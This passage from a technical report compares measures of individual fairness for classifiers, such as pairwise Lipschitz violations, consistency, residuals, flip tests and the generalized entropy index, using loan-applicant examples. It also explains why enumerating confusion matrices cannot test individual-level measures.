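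A criterion that identifies which member of a pair was mistreated also lets a regulator compare groups. Without that direction, if the only evidence is one pair with a member from each group, the violation counts equally for both groups. With it, the regulator can calculate what share of each group the classifier mistreats and still name the people concerned.

Identifying victims does not ensure that the remedy will help them. Ben-David and colleagues describe a set of bank applicants who are all similar, of whom a classifier accepts only one. If there are 100 applicants, the 99 it rejects have been mistreated. Yet the bank can remove all the evidence by rejecting the one it accepted. This harms that applicant without helping the others, and everyone is now rejected, as in the college example.

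Finite evidence can also be hard for an applicant to obtain. When a bank decides by lottery, an applicant who is refused while a friend is accepted may just have been unlucky. To prove a violation, the applicant would need to know both people's chances of acceptance, which usually only the bank can calculate.

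## How individual fairness is measured in data

One pair of applicants can show that a bank breaks the Lipschitz condition, but not how unfair the bank is overall. Most real classifiers use a cut-off, so they break the condition for some pairs. A lender choosing between two of them therefore needs a measure of how unfair each one is overall. Researchers use several such measures, which can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

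Six imaginary applicants show how most of the measures work. Each has a position on a line from 0 to 1, where a higher position means better finances. The distance between two applicants along the line is *d*, and a decision of 1 means acceptance.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Decision | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

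Two decisions look odd. The bank accepted B but refused the two applicants closest to B, and it refused F, who has the best finances.

### Counting pairs

The most direct measure is the share of pairs that break the Lipschitz condition. For *n* people it is

$$V=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } D(Mx_i,Mx_j)>d(x_i,x_j)}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

*V* is the share of pairs in the data that break the condition, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Calculating it requires a metric for the distance between people and each person's chance of acceptance, or just the decisions if the classifier is deterministic. Under total variation, two people with opposite decisions break the condition whenever they are less than 1 apart. Three of the six applicants got a loan and three did not, so 9 of the 15 pairs have opposite decisions. All 9 are less than 1 apart, so *V* is 0.6.

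Some of those pairs are not very similar. A and E, for example, are 0.55 apart. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) describes a measure that counts only the pairs of similar people who receive the same classification. The user has to define "similar". If it means within 0.1, the data contain four similar pairs (AB, AC, BC and DE), and in two of them both people receive the same classification. F is in none of the four pairs, so F's refusal does not affect the result.

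Both counts give a slight violation the same weight as a gross one. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues instead divide the difference between two people's predictions by the distance between the people, and take the value that 99% of pairs do not exceed:

$$LIP=Q_{0.99}\left\{\frac{|f(x_i)-f(x_j)|}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_2}\right\}.$$

One measure of individual fairness divides the difference in how a model treats two people by the distance between them, and takes the 99th percentile of this ratio over all pairs. The result has no upper limit, and a model counts as individually fair if it is at most 1. The 99th percentile is used instead of the maximum because it is more stable, but it can miss violations that affect a few people. Each person belongs to a share 2/*n* of all pairs, which is 0.2% for 1,000 loan applicants, so a bank could break the condition between four applicants and everybody else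 and still pass. The ratio is also undefined for two people at distance zero, so the measure leaves out the clearest violations, in which people who match on everything the distance metric includes are treated differently.

### Comparing people with their nearest neighbours

The consistency score, which Zemel and colleagues introduced in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), compares each person only with the *k* people most like them. With *ŷ* for a decision and *N*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*) for the *k* nearest neighbours of person *i*, it is

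$$C=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat y_i-\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\hat y_j\right|.$$

The score is calculated from people's features, a distance measure and the decisions, without using true labels. It ranges from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no decisions, a score of 1 means that everyone got the same decision as all *k* of their neighbours.

With *k* = 2, the gap between B's decision and the average of A's and C's is 1, and A and C each have a gap of 0.5 from their own neighbours' average. F's two nearest neighbours are E and D, who count even though they are 0.30 and 0.35 away. F therefore has a gap of 1, and D and E each have a gap of 0.5 because F is one of their two nearest neighbours. The average gap is 4/6, so the consistency is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33.

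AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness measures, uses five neighbours by default. Programming the score from a printed formula can introduce an error if the formula's brackets are misplaced. An older version of the AIF360 documentation puts the division by *k* outside the absolute value, so with five neighbours, a bank that accepts everyone would score 0.2 instead of 1.

A cut-off barely lowers consistency. Suppose 1,000 applicants have evenly spaced positions between 0 and 1, and the bank accepts the top half. With *k* = 4, only the two people nearest the cut-off on each side have a neighbour who got a different decision. The gaps between these four people's decisions and their neighbours' average add up to 1.5, so consistency is 0.9985. Yet about 50% of pairs break the Lipschitz condition, because every two people with opposite decisions are less than 1 apart. With 2,000 applicants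 evenly spaced over the same range, consistency rises to 0.99925, even though the closest two people with opposite decisions are half as far apart.

### What the average hides

Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025) argue in *Beyond Consistency* that the score's averaging can hide unfairness to individuals and that the result depends on the metric. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report and accept both criticisms.

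Two banks with a consistency of 0.8 illustrate the first criticism. At one bank, every applicant got the same decision as four of their five neighbours. At the other, 80% of applicants got the same decision as all five neighbours, and 20% got a different decision from all five. The average doesn't show this difference.

Waller and colleagues keep a separate score for each person, *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, which for yes-or-no decisions is the share of the *k* neighbours who got the same decision. Zhao and Ng, in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, give the formulas for two summaries of these scores. The Proportional Consistency Score (PCS) is the share of people who reach a threshold δ, and Balanced Conditioned Consistency (BCC) adds up the scores of only those people:

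$$PCS_\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[c_i\ge\delta],\qquad BCC_\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\delta].$$

PCS and BCC both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. With δ = 0.5, PCS distinguishes the two banks, since it is 1 at the first and 0.8 at the second, while BCC is 0.8 at both. PCS also depends awkwardly on *k*, the number of neighbours. With five neighbours, a person needs agreement from three of them to reach 0.5, but with ten neighbours five are enough. This probably explains why, for an ordinary model that Zhao and Ng trained on the Adult data, PCS rose from 0.914 to 0.921 between *k* = 5 and *k* = 10 while mean consistency fell from 0.893 to 0.876.

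Neither formula, as Zhao and Ng print it, adjusts for unequal class sizes, despite the word "balanced". Every person has a weight of 1/*n*, so a rare class contributes only in proportion to its size. Weighting people by true class would require true labels as an extra input.

The choice of distance metric can change the consistency score. Suppose applicant P earns €40,000 and owes €10,000, Q earns €46,000 and owes €10,000, and R earns €44,000 and owes €14,000. The Manhattan distance from P, which adds the differences in each feature, is 6 for Q and 8 for R (in thousands of euros), so Q is P's nearest neighbour. The Euclidean distance is 6 for Q and about 5.7 for R, so R is the nearest. If the bank accepted P and Q but refused R, then P's consistency with *k* = 1 is 1 under Manhattan distance and 0 under Euclidean distance.

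Published scores measure distance or similarity differently. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* describes consistency with Manhattan distance, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use Euclidean distance. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses Gower similarity, which can combine numbers with categories such as occupation. Two people score 1 on a category if they match and 0 if they don't. On a numerical feature, they score 1 minus their difference divided by the feature's range in the data. The similarity is the average score over all features. One very rich applicant can therefore change everyone's neighbours. If the range of incomes grows from €100,000 to €1 million, a difference of €10,000 lowers the income score by 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the other features have more influence on who counts as similar.

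One response is to let people try several metrics. Dwork and colleagues imagined a menu of metrics, each protecting certain attributes, from which users could choose. PyPI's *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package* describes an auditing dashboard with a similar purpose. Users choose how to measure the distance between attribute values, calculate five consistency-based measures, and look up particular people and those most similar to them. Auditors can use it to check whether a result holds under a different metric.

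### Residuals, and people without neighbours

Zhao and Ng also propose a measure of their own, which compares each person with everyone inside a fixed radius τ instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Closer people get more weight. With *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> for the distance between two people and γ for how quickly the weight falls with distance,

$$w_{ij}=\begin{cases}e^{-\gamma d_{ij}^2} & \text{if } d_{ij}\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad r_i=f(x_i)-\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}f(x_j)}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

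A person's unfairness score is the absolute value of their residual, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, and a score of 0 is perfect. For classification, *f* is a predicted probability, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The violation rate summarizes the whole dataset as the share of people whose score exceeds a tolerance ε.

The weighted average includes the person's own prediction, with a weight of 1. In the six-applicant example, a radius of 0.1 and almost equal weights give B a score of 0.67 and A and C scores of 0.33 each. D and E score 0 because their predictions are the same. F also scores 0, but only because nobody else is within 0.1, so the formula compares F's refusal with itself.

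Zhao and Ng state that a zero of this kind is not evidence of fairness. They include people without neighbours in the main violation rate, but also report a second rate that excludes them, along with coverage, which is the share of people with at least one neighbour. Coverage was 98.5% on the Adult data and 99.7% on COMPAS, but only 75% in one analysis of WHAS, a small dataset on heart attack survival. People without neighbours can never exceed the tolerance, so the main rate equals coverage times the second rate. With 75% coverage, a main rate of 30% would mean that 40% of the people with neighbours exceed the tolerance.

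A person with only a few neighbours gets the same advantage to a lesser degree. With *m* neighbours of equal weight, the score is *m*/(*m* + 1) times the gap between the person's prediction and the neighbours' average, so someone with one neighbour has a score of half that gap.

Widening the radius gives more people neighbours, but the added neighbours are less similar. Zhao and Ng tested this on the Adult data with a radius that linked the closest 5% of pairs and then one that linked the closest 25%. The share of people without neighbours fell from 2.9% to 0.4%, and the mean score rose from 0.15 to 0.22. The models also differed slightly, because the links were also used in training. In their main experiments, τ = 5 and γ = 0.001, so even the most distant neighbour has a weight of about 0.975 and the weighted average is almost the same as an unweighted one. On Adult, that radius gives the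 average person several hundred neighbours.

The Lipschitz condition limits the size of the residual. If predictions for any two people within τ of each other differ by at most *c* times their distance, nobody's residual exceeds *c*τ, because it is an average of differences that are each at most *c*τ. A small residual does not guarantee that the condition holds, because differences in opposite directions cancel. Someone with a prediction of 0.5 and neighbours with predictions of 0 and 1 has a residual of 0, although both neighbours' predictions differ from theirs by 0.5. Zhao and Ng therefore also report the average absolute difference between linked people's predictions, in which differences cannot cancel.

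Little can be concluded from one person's zero residual, but requiring a zero for everyone is stricter than the Lipschitz condition. In a set of people connected through chains of neighbours, the person with the highest prediction can have a zero residual only if all their neighbours have equally high predictions. The same then applies to the neighbours' neighbours, until everyone in the set has the same prediction. The Lipschitz condition would let predictions rise gradually along the chain. Training a model to shrink residuals therefore pushes it towards giving everyone in a chain the same prediction. When Zhao and Ng strengthened such a penalty on COMPAS, mean consistency with five neighbours rose from 0.880 to 0.990. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive above a random negative, fell from 0.674 to 0.618, where 0.5 is random guessing.

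On both Adult and COMPAS, strengthening the penalty generally improved Waller and colleagues' measures too, but the two approaches often identified different people as unfairly treated. The rank correlation between people's scores was modest on Adult and close to zero for many of the COMPAS models. One person in the Adult data got the opposite classification from all five nearest neighbours, yet had one of the smallest residuals in the dataset. Zhao and Ng attribute such mismatches to the difference between yes-or-no classifications and probabilities, but that cannot fully explain this case. The person's predicted probability was 0.04 and the five neighbours' were presumably above 0.5, so a comparison with those five alone would have produced a large residual. The wider radius must have included many other people with low predictions. Whether this person appears to be treated unfairly therefore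 depends on how many people count as neighbours.

Zhao and Ng address the problem of averaging with a penalty that gives large residuals extra weight. They tested it on predictions of employees' salaries. With an ordinary average, 7.6% of people had residuals above the tolerance. A version of the penalty that approximates the largest residual reduced this to 1.3% but raised the average prediction error by a third.

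### Changing only the protected attribute

A flip test changes a person's protected attribute from *g* to *g*′, leaves the rest of the file alone, and runs the classifier again. The score is the share of people whose decision stays the same:

$$F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\left[\hat y(x_i,g_i)=\hat y(x_i,g_i')\right].$$

This measure ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. It requires neither true labels nor a distance, but the auditor must be able to run the classifier on altered files. Any classifier that does not take the attribute as an input automatically scores 1, even if it refuses everyone from certain neighbourhoods. The insurer that charges more for red cars would also score 1.

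The altered file may also describe an impossible person. The Adult data record some people as husbands or wives, so changing only the recorded sex turns a husband into a female husband. Zhao and Ng found that two flip-type scores from earlier work, one for race and gender and one for spouse, generally improved on Adult as they strengthened their penalty. They also say they left sensitive attributes out of the model's inputs. Flipping only those attributes therefore could not have changed any prediction, so the tests presumably altered related features as well.

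### Inequality in what people get

None of these measures considers whether a decision was right. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, object to the Lipschitz condition on this ground. If a classifier satisfies the condition, so does one that reverses all its decisions, and a court could therefore pass while releasing exactly the defendants who will go on to break the terms of their release. Their alternative comes from economics, where researchers use indices to measure how unequally a population shares its income. In place of income they use the benefit a person gets from a decision, relative to what the person's true label *y* deserves:

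$$b_i=\hat y_i-y_i+1.$$

| Result | Decision *ŷ* | True label *y* | Benefit *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True negative | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| False positive | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| False negative | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A correct decision is thus worth 1, an undeserved loan 2 and an undeserved refusal 0. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that other values could be used, depending on the task. The generalized entropy index then measures how unequal the benefits are. With μ for the mean benefit and α for a constant other than 0 or 1, it is

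$$\mathcal E^\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{b_1^\alpha+\dots+b_n^\alpha}{n\,\mu^\alpha}-1\right).$$

(Pérez-Peralta and colleagues print the factor as α(1 − α), which would make the index negative for α = 2.)

Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments, which makes the index half the difference between the mean of *b*² divided by μ² and 1. Both means follow from counts of errors. If every decision were correct, the benefits would add up to *n*. Each false positive adds 1 to that sum and each false negative subtracts 1, so

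$$\mu=1+\frac{FP-FN}{n}.$$

The squared benefits are 1 for a correct decision, 4 for a false positive and 0 for a false negative. Each false positive therefore adds 3 to the sum of squares and each false negative subtracts 1, which gives

$$\mathcal E^2=\frac12\left[\frac{1+(3FP-FN)/n}{\left(1+(FP-FN)/n\right)^2}-1\right].$$

Speicher and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same ten people. One makes two false positives and two false negatives, so μ is 1 and the index is ½(1.4 − 1) = 0.2. The other makes three of each, and its index is ½(1.6 − 1) = 0.3. Both results match the published values. Whenever false positives and false negatives are equally common, the index is half the error rate.

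The lowest value of the index is 0, which means that everyone gets the same benefit. This normally requires every decision to be correct, but the index is also 0 if every decision is a false positive, as when a bank lends to all its applicants and they all default. The highest value is (*n* − 1)/2, when one person gets all the benefit. If every decision is a false negative, the mean benefit is zero and the index is undefined.

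False negatives usually raise the index more than false positives do. Suppose ten applicants look identical to the bank and four of them would repay. Refusing all ten produces four false negatives and an index of 0.33, while accepting all ten produces six false positives and an index of 0.05. This is consistent with a theorem by Speicher and colleagues that the fairest classifier by their measure need not be the most accurate. Because the two errors are weighted differently, the index also depends on which class counts as positive. For COMPAS, Speicher and colleagues therefore make "will not reoffend" the positive class, so that a positive decision is the desirable one.

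For the original bank with 200 applicants, 13 false positives and 35 false negatives give an index of about 0.144. The index splits exactly into a part between groups, calculated as if everyone got their group's mean benefit, and a part within groups. The mean benefit is 0.98 in the protected group and 0.80 in the other, because the bank refuses more of the other group's repayers. The part between groups is only about 0.005, so nearly all the inequality is within the groups. Speicher and colleagues prove that minimising only the part between groups raises the total if the classifier with the lowest total does not also have the smallest possible part between groups.

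The index also satisfies an axiom called anonymity, meaning that it depends only on the benefits and not on who receives them. Speicher and colleagues list this as an advantage over the Lipschitz condition, which depends on people's features. But anonymity also means that the index cannot compare similar people, except in the limited sense that two people with the same true label deserve the same decision. Swapping a well-qualified repayer for a badly qualified one leaves the index unchanged, and no group criterion detects the swap either. Although Speicher and colleagues call the index a measure of individual unfairness, it can be computed from the confusion matrix, using only *FP*, *FN* and *n*. Splitting it by group requires the same counts for each group.

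The index and consistency both measure individual fairness, but they can rank the same two policies in opposite order, as the six applicants show. Suppose B, D and E would repay and the other three would not. The bank's decisions are then all correct, so the index is 0, its perfect value, while consistency is 0.33. If the bank instead refuses all six, consistency rises to 1 and the index worsens to 0.5.

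The table lists what each measure requires in addition to the classifier's decisions or predictions.

| Measure | Range | Perfect value | True labels | Features | Distance | Running the classifier again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs breaking the condition | 0 to 1 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 99% point of pair ratios | 0 upwards | 1 or less | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consistency, PCS and BCC | 0 to 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
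| Residual | 0 to 1 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flip test | 0 to 1 | 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generalized entropy, α = 2 | 0 to (*n* − 1)/2 | 0 | Yes | No | No | No |

The entropy index is therefore the only measure in the table that an auditor can calculate from a bank's confusion matrix alone. The measures based on pairs and neighbours also require each applicant's position relative to the others, which the confusion matrix does not record.

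## Why counting confusion matrices cannot test individual-level measures

The group criteria depend only on the eight counts in a confusion matrix, so anyone can study how they behave without a dataset or a classifier. The method is to list every possible matrix, calculate a criterion for each, and count how often each value occurs. Brzezinski and colleagues used it to study how a rare class affects the six criteria. It does not work for consistency and most other individual-level measures, because the same matrix can occur with many values of each measure.

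When Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity, they set aside the problem of rare classes. They observed that an auditor can estimate the eight quantities very accurately when classes and groups are "reasonably well balanced", and then treated those quantities as known. Brzezinski and colleagues asked what happens without that balance.

### Listing every matrix for 56 people

A confusion matrix for two groups divides *n* people among eight entries. To count the possibilities, picture the people in a row and insert seven dividers, which separate the row into eight parts, some of them perhaps empty. For 56 people there are

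$$\binom{56+7}{7}=553{,}270{,}671$$

ways to do this. A computer with an Apple M2 Pro chip took 82 minutes to generate them all. Brzezinski and colleagues chose 56 because it is divisible by eight and because the full list for a much larger number would not have fitted into 32 GB of memory.

They treat every matrix as equally likely, so the share of matrices with a given value is the probability of that value. They then compare the distributions at imbalance ratios and group ratios of 1/28, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 27/28. At the most extreme ratios, only two of the 56 people belong to the rarer class or the smaller group.

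The approach comes from research on measures of accuracy. In *On the Dynamics of Classification Measures for Imbalanced and Streaming Data*, Brzezinski, Stefanowski and colleagues (2019) listed all possible confusion matrices for 160 examples and studied eight measures, including precision and recall. The distribution of accuracy was triangular when the classes were equally large and flattened as one class became rarer. The distribution of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, kept the same shape throughout.

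### Eight properties

To compare the fairness criteria, the 2024 study defines eight properties. The six criteria form three pairs, and both members of a pair get the same result on each property:

| Property | Meaning | Accuracy equality, statistical parity | Equal opportunity, predictive equality | Positive and negative predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity to IR changes | Same distribution at every IR | No | No | No |
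| Immunity to GR changes | Same distribution at every GR | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Resolution stability | Many distinct values at every IR and GR | Yes | No | No |
| Fairness symmetry | Distribution symmetric around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| IR symmetry | Same distribution at IR and 1 − IR | Yes | No | No |
| GR symmetry | Same distribution at GR and 1 − GR | Yes | Yes | No |
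| Perfect fairness stability | Nearly constant chance of a zero | Yes | No | No |
| Undefined values | When the formula divides by zero | Only if a group is empty | Extreme GR, or too few people in the relevant class | Extreme GR |

Accuracy equality and statistical parity have identical distributions, because swapping true negatives and false positives turns one formula into the other. Class imbalance changes their distributions only moderately. Both measures still take a wide range of values, and the chance of a perfect score stays about the same.

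Equal opportunity depends only on the positives, so when positives are rare it takes very few values, is often undefined, and is much more likely to be exactly zero. The same happens to predictive equality when negatives are rare. The two predictive parities also take fewer values and more often equal zero when either class is rare. Their distributions become lopsided when the groups differ in size, so they tend to favor one group.

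Brzezinski and colleagues also checked whether accurate classifiers are less likely to count as fair. They found that a perfect fairness score is possible at every level of accuracy. Matrices with accuracy far from 50%, in either direction, were more often close to zero on the fairness criteria.

They recommend accuracy equality and statistical parity as the most reliable criteria for imbalanced data. They would choose between equal opportunity and predictive equality based on which class is rare, and would use the predictive parities mainly when classes and groups are fairly balanced.

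### Where the perfect scores come from

Two cases are simple enough to calculate exactly. Each has 28 protected applicants and 28 others. In the first, 28 of the 56 applicants would repay; in the second, only two would. The percentages below were calculated for this report using the study's method and are not taken from the paper.

| | 28 repayers | 2 repayers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of matrices | 809,999 | 7,834 |
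| Accuracy equality is zero | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Equal opportunity is zero | 2.2% | 20.0% |
| Equal opportunity is undefined | 0.2% | 60.0% |
| Positive predictive parity is zero | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Positive predictive parity is undefined | 1.1% | 4.2% |

With two repayers, equal opportunity is undefined when both are in the same group, because the other group has no true positive rate. If each group has one repayer, each group's rate is either 0 or 1, so the difference between the rates can only be −1, 0 or 1. It is 0, a perfect score, in half of these matrices, but only because the bank accepted both repayers or refused both.

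In nearly all the matrices with two repayers where positive predictive parity reaches zero, neither group has an accepted applicant who would repay. The share of good loans is then 0% in both groups, so a bank whose loans all default gets a perfect score on this measure.

### The test on census data

To see whether real classifiers show the same pattern, Brzezinski and colleagues used the Adult income data, with high earners as the positive class and women as the protected group. They drew subsets of about 1,100 people. In each, they set either IR or GR to one of 15 values between 0.01 and 0.99 and kept the other at 0.5. Women and men had the same base rate in every subset, so the classes could become unequal without opening a gap between the groups. With an IR of 0.1, for example, a subset contains 55 high earners and 495 others of each sex. (The paper's own example accidentally swaps the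 two ratios.)

They trained six kinds of classifier on two-thirds of each subset and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this 50 times with different random splits. The classifiers were k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network, all with default settings.

Accuracy equality and statistical parity were the most stable as IR changed. Equal opportunity became erratic when high earners were rare, and predictive equality did when they were very common. The predictive parities were more erratic still. Brzezinski and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the predictive parities divide by the number of people the classifier accepts or refuses. A classifier that accepts hardly anyone therefore makes positive predictive parity unstable, however many actual positives there are. Changing GR made little difference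 to any of the six measures.

The results agree with the enumeration, but they do not isolate the effect it describes, because the classifiers also got much worse as high earners became rare. At an IR of 0.01, a subset has 11 high earners and a test set has three or four. The random forest recognised 83% of high earners in balanced data but only 3% at this ratio, or roughly one person in every ten runs. Logistic regression fell from 74% to 4%. The nearest-neighbour classifier apparently put nobody in the high-earning class, so its true positive rate was 0 for both women and men. These equal rates count as perfect equal opportunity, but positive predictive parity is undefined because there are no positive predictions.

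### How far the results reach

The assumption that all matrices are equally likely matters most. In a group of 14 repayers, it makes accepting none, accepting seven and accepting all 14 equally probable, at 1 in 15 each. A competent bank would very rarely refuse all 14. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong but defend it as the most inclusive. They argue that classifiers can temporarily make mostly wrong predictions when the world changes after training, and that people disagree about how accurate a classifier must be to be good enough. They suggest that later studies could give the matrices different probabilities.

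*Never mind the metrics* (2022) takes a step in that direction for measures of accuracy by deriving their distributions from explicit models of uncertainty. Among other tools, it uses the beta-binomial distribution, which models the number of people accepted when the acceptance rate is itself drawn from a range of plausible rates. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, each count from 0 to 14 has a probability of 1 in 15, as in the enumeration. If the plausible rates instead follow a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, which has a mean of 90%, the chance that the bank refuses all 14 repayers drops to about 1 in 800,000.

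The problem with rare classes remains under this more realistic assumption. If each group has one repayer and the bank accepts each with a 90% chance, both get the same decision 82% of the time instead of 50%, so perfect equal opportunity is even more common and just as uninformative.

The small population is a separate problem. Brzezinski and colleagues concede that using 56 people may exaggerate how often the criteria are zero or undefined, but maintain that the eight properties hold for datasets of any size. For equal opportunity, this is true only in a strict sense. With 560 people and 20 repayers, IR is still 1/28, but equal opportunity is zero in about 4% of matrices, down from 20% with 56 people, and undefined in about 2.4%, down from 60%. As a dataset grows, each group's true positive rate approaches an even spread between 0 and 1, so the distribution of equal opportunity approaches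 the same triangle at every IR. The distribution of accuracy equality still depends on the class sizes in a large dataset, because a group's accuracy is an average of its true positive and true negative rates, weighted by how common each class is.

The number of repayers in each group matters more for equal opportunity than the imbalance ratio. If 1% of a bank's million applicants would repay, the bank still has 10,000 repayers, so it has no reason to avoid the criterion.

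A stable criterion can also be insensitive to unfairness. Suppose a protected group and another group each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 10 would repay. The bank accepts the 10 repayers in the other group and refuses everyone else. Equal opportunity is −1, the worst possible value, but accuracy equality and statistical parity are both only −0.01, because the bank correctly refuses 990 applicants in each group. Choosing these two criteria for their stability would therefore hide the fact that the bank refuses every repayer in the protected group and none in the other.

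*Algorithmic Fairness on Imbalanced Credit Scoring Datasets* (2025) found that, in several public lending datasets, fairness measures based on a particular score cut-off often underestimated disparities when one class was very rare. Measures that use the whole range of scores were more consistent.

The Adult experiment used only one dataset, and its authors call for more tests. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) provides some related evidence on how much biases in the data could change several fairness criteria. Positive predictive parity was especially fragile on Adult, COMPAS and several other datasets, and its fragility increased with imbalance. The fragility of negative predictive parity was almost unrelated to imbalance, although the two criteria are mirror images in the enumeration. On some other datasets, including German Credit, negative predictive parity was among the most fragile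 criteria. The enumeration's rankings are therefore a reasonable warning about the predictive parities, but they do not reliably predict which criterion will do worst on a given dataset.

### Two classifiers with the same matrix

Brzezinski and colleagues state that their study does not cover individual fairness. They write that "methods different than the one proposed in this paper are required" to find out how class imbalance affects individual fairness measures, but they do not explain why. The argument below, including its example and counts, is original to this report.

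Consider eight loan applicants, four in each group. Both groups have one applicant at each of the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Those with 0.8 or 0.9 would repay and the others would default. The distance between two people is the difference between their scores, and group membership does not count. Two classifiers each accept one person from each group:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
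| Would repay | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier A, protected group | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Classifier A, other group | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Classifier B, protected group | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Classifier B, other group | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

Both classifiers produce one true positive, one false negative, no false positives and two true negatives in each group. Because the two groups have the same counts, all six group criteria are exactly zero for both classifiers. Adding more criteria would not solve this in general, since Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of group criteria can certify fairness.

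Consistency with one neighbour differs between A and B. Each person's nearest neighbour is the person with the same score in the other group, at distance zero. Under A, all four pairs of neighbours get matching decisions, so consistency is 1. Under B, the two people at 0.9 get opposite decisions, and so do the two at 0.8. The decisions of four of the eight people therefore differ from their neighbour's by 1, so the average gap is 0.5 and consistency is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

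Other individual-level measures also distinguish the two. Suppose a regulator sets the distance *d* at ten times the difference in scores. A then satisfies the Lipschitz condition, because the closest people it treats differently, at 0.8 and 0.9, are exactly 1 apart. B breaks the condition for the two pairs at distance zero. A flip test changes each applicant's group and checks whether the decision changes. A's decisions never do. If B requires a score of 0.9 from protected applicants and 0.8 from the others, the test reverses its decision for four of the eight applicants.

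| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FN, FP, TN in each group | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 2 |
| All six group criteria | 0 | 0 |
| One-neighbour consistency | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairs breaking the Lipschitz condition | 0 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| Flip test | 1 | 0.5 |

Consistency is not a function of the confusion matrix, because the same matrix gives two different consistency values here. The matrix would therefore have no single place in a histogram like those of Brzezinski and colleagues.

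### How many sets of decisions one matrix covers

The example works because a confusion matrix records how many people of each kind the bank accepts, but not which ones. Every applicant belongs to one of four cells: protected repayers, protected defaulters, other repayers and other defaulters. Within a cell, the bank can take a loan from one person and give it to another without changing any of the eight counts. The number of different sets of decisions that share a matrix is

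$$\binom{TP_p+FN_p}{TP_p}\binom{FP_p+TN_p}{FP_p}\binom{TP_u+FN_u}{TP_u}\binom{FP_u+TN_u}{FP_u}.$$

For the eight applicants, this is 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 4. The bank can accept either repayer in each group. Two of the four possibilities have a consistency of 1 and two have 0.5.

The number grows quickly. Take 56 people, as in the enumeration, with 14 in each cell and half of each cell accepted. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven people from 14, so this single matrix covers

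$$\binom{14}{7}^4=3{,}432^4\approx1.4\times10^{14}$$

sets of decisions. For the bank with 200 applicants in the original loan example, the number is about 1.4 × 10<sup>36</sup>.

Consistency can be 1 for one of these possibilities and 0 for another. Suppose each of the 28 protected people has a counterpart in the other group with the same features and the same true label, and nobody else is as close. If the bank accepts seven protected people from each class and their seven counterparts, everyone gets the same decision as their nearest neighbour, and consistency is 1. If it accepts the same protected people but the counterparts of those it refused, the eight counts stay the same, but everyone gets the opposite decision to their nearest neighbour, and consistency is 0.

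Listing sets of decisions instead of matrices would not repair the method, because even a complete list of decisions does not determine consistency. In the eight-person example, if B's decisions stay the same but the two repayers in the other group exchange scores, the accepted one has 0.9 and the refused one has 0.8. Consistency then rises from 0.5 to 1, although no decision, label or group membership has changed. The number of sets is a smaller obstacle. For 56 people there are 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which is 130 million times the number of matrices, but random sampling could make that manageable.

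Any study of consistency therefore has to specify where people are in relation to each other, using real data or an assumed distribution. This gives up the main advantage of enumeration, that its results do not depend on a dataset. Dividing the matrix into finer cells, say by credit score, would restore some of the missing information. But to capture every difference that a metric might count, the cells would have to be so small that most held one person, and the matrix would then reproduce the dataset.

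The equal-likelihood assumption also gives unequal weight to different sets of individual decisions. A matrix in which the bank accepts everyone covers exactly one set of decisions, while the balanced matrix above covers 140 trillion. The enumeration gives both matrices the same weight, but if every set of decisions were equally likely, the balanced matrix would get 140 trillion times as much.

### Measures that the matrix does determine

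The generalized entropy index is the main exception, since it depends only on the numbers of false positives and false negatives. For the eight applicants, it is about 0.17 under both A and B.

Brzezinski and colleagues could therefore have included the index in their study. Including it would have been easier than including the six criteria, because 56 people allow only 1,653 combinations of the two errors. Speicher and colleagues also require that copying the whole population leave the index unchanged, so the index depends only on the shares of the two errors, not on the number of people. The method would work equally well for other benefit values that depended only on the four types of result.

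A less obvious exception is the share of pairs that break the Lipschitz condition. For yes-or-no decisions about people who are all less than 1 apart, it is simply the share of pairs with opposite decisions. With *a* people accepted out of *n*, that is

$$\frac{a(n-a)}{n(n-1)/2},$$

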